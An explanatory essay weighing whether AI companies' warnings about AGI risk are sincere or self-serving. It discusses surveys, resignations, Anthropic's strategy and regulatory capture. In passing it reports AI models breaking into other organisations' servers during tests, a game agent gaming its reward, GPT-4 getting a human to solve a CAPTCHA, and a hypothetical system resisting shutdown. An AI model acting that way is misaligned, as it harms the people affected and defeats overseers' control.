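# Why the technology industry engages with AGI risk, and how to tell concern from positioning

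## AGI risk and the companies that speak about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of them say it could endanger humanity. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, repeated that warning in essays and posts and before the United Nations. They asked for regulation and independent tests of new models before release. Others in the industry, including chip makers and venture investors, think the danger is exaggerated.

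In an Associated Press story on September 27, which ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Burke offered two possible answers, political advantage before the US midterm elections and money from the share listings that investors were expecting. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

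Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks of AI can be real while warnings about them work as advertising. A company's motives are little evidence about the danger itself, just as the profits of smoke alarm makers are little evidence about how often houses burn.

### What AGI risk means

Companies do not agree on what would count as AGI, and OpenAI's own definitions differ. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which economists could in principle check against paid jobs. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". There is no obvious test for this, so the company has some room to decide when AGI has arrived. Superintelligence is a step beyond either definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses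 the word for a system far better than people in nearly every field.

AGI risk is the possibility that very capable AI causes a catastrophe. A system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it (loss of control). People might use it to cause harm on a huge scale, for instance by creating and spreading a deadly disease (misuse). A government or company might use it to dominate everyone else (concentrated power). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, covered all of these in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Semafor's summary, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, lists an AI that seizes power, autocratic states that use AI for repression and individuals who make bioweapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worried in *Our principles* (2026) about a future in which "a small handful of companies", presumably including OpenAI,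 control superintelligence.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, groups the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. It counts loss of control as a malfunction. Existential risk is a narrower term, covering human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

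Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is "itself a hard research problem", as OpenAI concedes in *Built for broad benefit*. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives an example from a racing game. Developers rewarded an agent for points, expecting that this would lead it to win races, but it learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing. The mistake is harmless in a game, but Bostrom's best-known thought experiment takes it to the extreme. A superintelligent system told to make paper clips takes over resources that people need, and it fights anyone who tries to switch it off because it could then make no more paper clips. Brookings, a think tank that counts Meta among its donors, ranks extinction well below present-day harms but accepts that misalignment is a real problem.

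By the summer of 2026, people worried about AGI risk had some actual incidents to cite. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to observers in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand, which makes the cases weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

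### Three groups with a stake

Frontier companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta, train some of the most capable AI models in the world. Their staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out, and see early data on later models months ahead. Some of their alarm may therefore come from things that outsiders cannot check. These companies also have the most to sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, the company was winning the race, preparing to list its shares and talking up a $30 trillion market. Karpf asked why the industry should police itself, an objection that does not depend on whether Amodei was sincere.

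Suppliers and platforms sell what the frontier companies need, or sell AI on to everyone else. Nvidia designs the chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and build AI into their own products. A chip maker earns money whichever laboratory wins, but a long slowdown would reduce its orders. The groups overlap. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic, while Google trains frontier models, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic.

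Investors are the venture firms and funds that finance the laboratories and, once a laboratory goes public, anyone who buys its shares. They want a return, but they disagree about whether talk of catastrophe helps them get one. ABC News reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Donald Trump's council of science advisers, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down.

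### Five forms of engagement

What these groups do about AGI risk falls into five forms.

- Public statements are essays, speeches, interviews and posts. On November 30, 2026, for example, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
- Cultural endorsements lend a well-known name to somebody else's book, film or letter, as when Musk told his Twitter followers in August 2014 that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading.
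- Funding pays for research or for defences: Altman promised in April 2026 that OpenAI would make "significant use" of its foundation's resources to help society withstand new risks, engineered pathogens among them.
- Self-imposed rules are promises that a company makes about its own conduct. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a document on how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable.
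- Political spending and lobbying aim at the law itself. Amodei, for one, gave a Senate committee his case for regulation in July 2023, testimony that he cites in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

The forms differ a good deal in how much they require. Recommending a book takes a minute. In December, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had put off the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic thereby gave up time in a race it was winning.

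### The 2023 statement and the main dates

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It is the industry's best-known endorsement of this concern. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, all signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives of Microsoft and Google also signed, but leaders from Meta had not.

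Senior figures at several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed, as did Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed. Nobody from Nvidia or Amazon is among the first fifty names.

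Signing committed nobody to any specific action. The statement didn't call for a pause, a law or a budget, so a chief executive could sign it and still order more chips. An open letter two months earlier had gone much further, asking for an immediate halt to work on more powerful systems. The center intended its statement only to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show experts who took those risks seriously how many others did too.

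Concern about AGI risk is older than most of the companies that speak about it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not trust a for-profit laboratory to build AGI safely. The leading laboratory at the time belonged to Google. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it sceptically.

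| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warn that people may be unable to control AI; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Brookings |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit | Axios |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter, with a promise to help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first | The Next Web, OpenAI |
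| March 2023 | Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others call for a pause in an open letter | Serazio |
| May 30, 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the extinction statement | Center for AI Safety |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, leaves and complains that safety has taken second place to "shiny products" | Axios |
| February 2025 | Governments at the Paris AI summit shift their attention away from existential risk | Brookings |
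| January 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their own models | ABC7 Los Angeles |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning; Amodei calls for slower progress four days later | Axios, ABC7 Los Angeles |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump meets AI executives, Amodei among them, at the White House | Serazio |
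| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence; Anthropic moves a training run from November to January | OpenAI, Landymore |

The dates of these warnings offer some evidence for both concern and positioning. A few warnings come from people who had almost nothing to sell at the time, but the loudest come just before share listings of a size few companies have attempted.

### What the companies might want

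Seven motives keep coming up: moral concern, recruitment, sales, fundraising, influence over rules, legal protection and legitimacy.

The simplest motive for talking about AGI risk is moral concern, since some of the people in charge may believe that AI could do terrible harm and want to prevent it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Recruitment is a related motive, because a researcher who fears the technology would probably rather work for managers who share the fear.

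Critics tend to explain companies' talk of AGI risk as a way to boost sales and fundraising. Serazio argues that customers will assume a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also handle some work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that tales of rogue AI impress investors and get printed in the press. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, says that the big laboratories also use safety to look like the safest bet for investors and suppliers, and so build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. His comments come from a passage of the Associated Press story reproduced in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026).

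According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the most popular cynical explanation is that companies warn about AGI risk to influence regulation. A company that raises the alarm gets a hearing when officials write the law, and it may steer them towards rules that it can afford and a start-up cannot. This is called regulatory capture, where regulation ends up serving the firms it governs. A more mundane explanation is legal protection. A company that sells shares to the US public has to disclose its risks, and shareholders have a harder time suing over a danger that it spelled out in advance.

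The remaining benefit of talking about AGI risk is legitimacy, meaning that people trust the firm with something dangerous. It can also let the firm avoid less comfortable subjects. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was crowding out other safety problems, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

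Those who play down the danger of AGI ought to face the same suspicion. Chip makers want orders, platforms want customers who are not afraid of the product, and venture investors want light regulation for the start-ups they own. If having a stake in the outcome discredits Anthropic's warnings, it also discredits a chip maker's reassurances.

None of the seven motives rules out the others. Somebody could start a company out of fear of AGI, discover that the fear attracts good engineers, and later mention it to investors because it is true and because it helps. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", which is a claim about their effect. We can't infer why someone gave a warning from its effect on a share price. Alexander, who rejects the cynical explanations outright, replies that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.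 That is good evidence about where the belief came from, but not about how a marketing department uses it ten years later.

A company also consists of different groups of people. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opens its argument against OpenAI's later restructuring with those words. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was considering a share listing. Employees differ from their employers and from each other. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he quit and asked for a pause, and ABC News reported that the companies used his post to show off their own safety work. Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the odds above 10% within a decade, but stayed in his job.

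Boards and investors can also disagree. Under OpenAI's charter, the company's main duty is to humanity, and the nonprofit board responsible for that duty dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft and other investors wanted him back, and so did most of the staff, many of whom held equity. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

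## The view that the concern is sincere

The companies can be sincere even if some of their warnings are self-interested, as long as their leaders believe what they say and the belief did not start as marketing. Alexander, who calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false", gave three reasons in October 2026: AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried as the executives, the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

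### Experts without a stake

Alexander argues that people with nothing to sell are no calmer about the danger of AI than people who own shares. If companies had invented the danger to sell their products, we would expect people without shares to be calmer. The main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

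The survey is the fourth in a series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method, which has changed little between rounds. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone who had recently published in six leading venues and whose contact details it could find. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and the team paid people to answer. The main question is what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". Disempowerment would include a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

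In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a median answer of 5% for the 2023 round, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. When another group was asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI, 51% gave at least 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The share was 41% in a further group, which was asked only about the next hundred years. These numbers are rough, and a small change of wording can determine whether headlines report the share as over half.

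Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. AI Impacts considers that normal or even high for a survey of this kind, but it leaves room for worried researchers to reply more often than others. Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% when the audience of a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question. Grace has a good reply to this worry, since the median was still 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not produce the result. Less comfortably, the same check shows that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

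Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that an earlier round of the survey promoted the idea of extinction by asking about it in this way. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They cite a 2022 study that put a similar question to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. In the 2023 survey, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that concern about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

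The survey shows that serious worry about extinction is common among people who own no AI company. It can't show that they are "just as concerned" as the executives, who did not answer it as a group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found the sharpest divide between safety researchers and other AI experts. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A person's speciality therefore seems to predict the worry. Safety researchers may know more about the danger, or they may have chosen the field because they already feared it.

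### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. Bengio, a professor, turned to activism the same year and said he regretted his life's work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

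Alexander counts Bengio and Hinton as experts unaffiliated with a major AI company. That is fair for Bengio, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned, so he belongs with the people who gave up a stake. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Three people are a tiny sample, but they don't fit the view that people sound the alarm about AI because they profit from it.

Some employees risked or gave up more money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic. A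 day after the news of Coxon's resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

On October 5, three former insiders testified before the New York City Council. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Coxon thought that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI "on the current path". Kokotajlo said the field was "more like psychology than engineering" because developers train these systems and don't really design them. Companies might therefore fail to notice when their safety work had failed, he said.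 Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, but he had left over Google's deal with the Pentagon, so his resignation is poor evidence about extinction.

Giving up money is better evidence of belief than writing an essay, since someone who was pretending would usually keep the money. Leaving a company also has rewards, including attention and sometimes a role at a nonprofit whose donors share the fear. Anyone who doubts a company's sincerity because it gains from its warnings should count these rewards too, though they look small compared with giving up $2 million.

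These witnesses' opinions of their old employers are a bigger difficulty for Alexander. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of its race to superintelligence. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people no longer check it very carefully. The resignations are strong evidence that the fear is real inside the laboratories but much weaker evidence that the people in charge share it, and Coxon at least seems to doubt that they share it enough.

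Those who stay at the companies tend to give lower odds of disaster. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The three who testified in New York gave estimates from a third to 80%. Perhaps the most frightened people leave, or perhaps a salary makes people calmer. Neither explanation fits the claim that the companies are promoting the fear.

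### Old fears and bad business

For his second argument, Alexander traces Amodei's worry about superintelligence to a debate in 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book against building superintelligence, were among those warning about it at the time. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they recall telling Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

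Critics were already pressing this fear in conversations before 2015, so nobody could have invented it for investors in 2023. But those conversations are also awkward for the leaders, who heard the case against their plans from people who shared their fear and went ahead anyway.

The third argument is that feigning concern about extinction would be bad for business. A customer who hears that a product might kill everyone may decide not to buy it. A legislator may decide to ban it, which would hurt the leading company most. Talk of extinction has also done little to distract people from smaller harms. The New York hearing, for example, included subpoenaed witnesses and was held because the council was considering a package of AI bills.

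If the companies are using fear to sell, they are also inconsistent about it. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he left this threat out when he addressed Congress in 2023 and spoke instead about privacy, children's safety and disinformation, among other things. At the New York hearing, according to Gioino, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. The companies passed up good chances to frighten a large audience, though their failure to be candid on these occasions doesn't help their reputation for honesty.

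This is the weakest of Alexander's arguments. Companies often do things that turn out to be bad business, so a plot could exist even if it were stupid. A warning that hurts the industry might also help the one firm that looks most responsible.

### Why a worried person would build it

If the fear is sincere, it becomes harder to explain why the people who have it are building the technology. Amodei set out his answer in November 2026. It goes roughly like this:

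1. The size of the risk isn't fixed. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". Whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.
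2. Somebody will build it. Many organisations are able to, so one company's refusal would not keep powerful AI out of the world. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get there first.
3. A careful company can show the others how. It can publish safety techniques for rivals to adopt, and analyses of risk that help the public to oversee the whole industry.
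4. Rivals will follow because care pays. The best researchers prefer a responsible employer, so other employers have to become more responsible to compete for them. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top".
5. The overall risk therefore ends up lower than it would have been if the company had never existed.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that rivals follow, which Amodei supports with an anecdote. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they "chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates do this, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate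 it because it happens quietly, in many places at once.

The mechanism is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so an outsider can't check how often it has worked. It should also work best for practices that a candidate can see before joining. A candidate can easily cite a published policy when turning down an offer, but it is harder to judge from an interview whether engineers read the code that an AI has written. A rival could also adopt the policy without applying it diligently. And the mechanism would work just as well on a company that cared only about hiring. That makes it attractive as a strategy, but it also makes taking part in the race to the top weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

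Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He admits to "a real tension": a company that is ahead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy overall. He also wants the whole industry to slow down now, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

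Anthropic may lower the risk of catastrophe by setting a good example and raise it by adding competition. Nobody has measured either effect, but invented numbers can illustrate why their relative size matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without Anthropic, and its good example lowers that by four percentage points. The chance is then 18% if the extra competition adds two points, but 22% if it adds six, in which case sincere people have made things worse.

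### "If not us, someone worse"

Every company in the race can believe that others will build AGI anyway. OpenAI's founders distrusted for-profit laboratories such as Google's, so they started their own. Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI, then left and started Anthropic. If five laboratories all reason this way, all five will build it. Each will be right that the others would have gone ahead without it, but only because the others reasoned the same way.

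The argument could still be sound, because a single company that quit might change very little, and people can be stuck in a situation none of them wants. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

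The argument that others will build it anyway gets weaker as a company moves ahead, however. A laboratory in fifth place adds little danger by building what four others already have, but the leader builds things that nobody else has yet, and its example might save rivals months or years. The argument was a strong defence when Anthropic was a small newcomer, but the company's success has made it less convincing.

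Alexander has defended a bolder version of the argument, which he calls "plan C". The good companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use the extra time to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compared this with an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur. He found that the two differed in tone but hardly in substance, since both argue that AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore accelerate. Buterin's objection applies more to plan C than to Amodei, who explicitly disowns that kind of race. Still, a company that needs to be ahead to influence its rivals will end up racing a good deal.

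The "SURA" in Buterin's title stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that worried employees should quit and tell the world why. Alexander opposes making this the main strategy, though he supports a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that stopping is the obvious default for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone, and that "you need a damn good reason" to carry on. He also thinks that quitting publicly works. Coxon's case offers some support for this, since Amodei called for slower progress four days after the resignation, although he may well have started work on the essay earlier. Alexander and Mowshowitz both believe the danger is real but disagree about what someone with that belief should do, so a person's sincerity doesn't settle whether they should quit.

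People also tend to believe what is in their financial interest, usually without noticing. This is a more serious problem for the companies' defenders than the charge of lying, because it applies even if the leaders are honest. But it doesn't affect all their beliefs equally. The thought that AI might kill everyone is uncomfortable for the head of an AI company, and Amodei had it before there was any money in it. The conclusion that it is therefore better for their own company to build AI is much more comfortable, because it lets a frightened person keep the job, the shares and a good conscience.

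The people Alexander cites support the belief that AI is dangerous much better than the belief that building it helps. Hinton resigned, Coxon quit, Kokotajlo wants to wait until 2040, and Yudkowsky and Soares told Amodei not to do it. Those who agree with the executives about the danger but don't share in the profits mostly disagree with them about the remedy. Self-interest would produce that pattern, but so would people's choices about where to work, since those who think building AI helps will join the companies and those who think it does harm will leave.

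Opinion among the wider group of researchers also gives the executives a little support, or at least it used to. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 39% said that faster progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said the same of slower progress. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced models (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

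## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Critics give three main explanations of what an AI company gains by warning about AGI. A warning may advertise the product (publicity), lead to laws that hurt competitors (regulatory capture), or draw attention away from the harm that AI already does (distraction). Many critics treat these explanations as one, but each concerns a different audience and predicts different behaviour, so evidence for one can count against another. None of the three requires anyone to lie. Karpf, for example, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic but also thinks that Amodei is genuinely concerned.

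### Publicity

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who also invests in AI start-ups, explains the warnings as publicity in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He says that talking about the end of the world is an easy way to get attention, and that some investors conclude that a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". The company can then present itself as the careful supplier, whose product will be safe while its competitors' products are dangerous. Ng doesn't think this is always planned. He has watched people start with mild warnings, get attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist, until they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

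Only some dangers suggest that a product is valuable. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report to warn that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. No carmaker would do that, but the comparison is inexact because a truck that catches fire is simply a bad truck, while many of the dangers of AI are side effects of ability. A model that can break into a bank's computers has to be good at programming, so a warning about that danger can also advertise the model.

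If publicity were the main motive, companies would mostly warn about dangers that imply skill, such as hacking, weapon design and escape from human control. They would say much less about faults that imply poor workmanship, such as invented facts or biased hiring decisions. Their warnings would also cluster around product launches and fundraising, and would get stronger whenever they brought publicity.

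OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 in 2023 fits the first of these predictions. AI companies usually release a new model with a "system card", a document about its training, failures and safety tests. In the card for GPT-4, which no law required it to publish, OpenAI described how the model got a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), OpenAI left out the prompts and the help that people had given the model along the way. Quanta suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because no money could buy better advertising. However, careless editing could also explain the omission.

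The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated nearly the same version of the story, although he has no AI model to sell. Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech and the guest in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the seller's claims about how powerful a product is but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. A company whose critics do this hardly needs to exaggerate its product's power, because the critics already do.

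Criti-hype is a useful idea, but it is easy to misuse. A critic who repeats a seller's claim may still be repeating a true one. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) maps the dispute between researchers who study the present harms of AI and researchers who worry about losing control of it. It records a complaint from the second group that the first uses labels like "criti-hype" in place of arguments. The complaint seems fair when a critic offers only the label. For example, somebody who says that a model can find security holes is repeating its maker's claim, but testing the model would settle whether the claim is true.

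Publicity also explains changes of subject too easily. In April 2026, Olson (2026) observed in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that Altman and other leaders had stopped warning about extinction and now warned about lost jobs. That looks like good salesmanship, since an employer who hears that software can replace staff may want to buy it. Five months later, just before their share listings, the same leaders were warning about danger to humanity again, which also looks like good salesmanship. Axios noted that almost any version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. An explanation that fits whatever a company says is weak until its supporters name something the company would not say.

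Ng's claim that the warnings escalated gradually is easier to check, and Altman's record doesn't fit it well. Altman was blunter about extinction in 2015, before he had a product, than in his 2023 testimony to Congress, after ChatGPT had become famous.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. Established firms support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep newcomers out. Applied to AI, the explanation goes like this:

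1. A leading company warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and legislators decide that they have to act.
2. The legislators don't understand the technology well, so they ask the people who build it.
3. The company recommends what it already does, for instance testing models for dangerous abilities before release.
4. The legislators make this compulsory. The company has already hired its testers, but a smaller rival has to find the money.
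5. Some rivals fall behind or give up, and the leader faces less competition.

There is good evidence for the second step. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Public fear increases the risk of capture because it puts legislators in a hurry.

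Supporters of regulation saw the problem early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, conceded that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that rules based on private-sector expertise might favour the industry.

The rivals with the most to lose are probably those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't monitor its use or withdraw it. A law requiring developers to monitor use, or to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, would be a fairly small burden for Anthropic but could end open-weight releases. Ng accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to impose such burdens on their open competitors. He also declares an interest, describing himself as "strongly pro open source".

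Karpf makes the capture argument about Anthropic. Amodei's September essay asked for outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, a set of rules that AI companies in democratic countries would all adopt, and coordination with China. Karpf argues that each would help Anthropic and that Amodei would revise any of them that got in Anthropic's way. Anthropic already does much of the testing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf prefers an idea from Lina Khan, who used to chair the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection and competition agency). She suggests that the commission could enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

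The overlap between Anthropic's practice and Amodei's proposals is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks, because a company that sincerely believed in testing would also adopt it first and then ask for a law. Anthropic's response to a rule that would force it to change would be more informative, and the liability that Khan and Karpf want might be such a rule. Coordination with China also fits oddly on Karpf's list. If it slowed everyone equally, Anthropic would keep its lead but have to wait longer for the revenue from better models.

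For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics, a foundation's grantmakers and think-tank researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They defined capture more broadly than Stigler did, as any policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, so weak rules could count as well as strict ones.

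Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to hurt competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. The other thought that such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, presumably because that cost already keeps small firms out. But a former congressional staffer described something close to Karpf's theory, saying that large companies may want the law to match their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

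One of the two reasons for doubt no longer holds, since by September 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row. The point about training costs still applies to a start-up that wants to build a frontier model from scratch, but it applies less well to a company that releases a cheaper open-weight model a few months behind the leaders. That company is a real competitor, and a demanding law could stop it.

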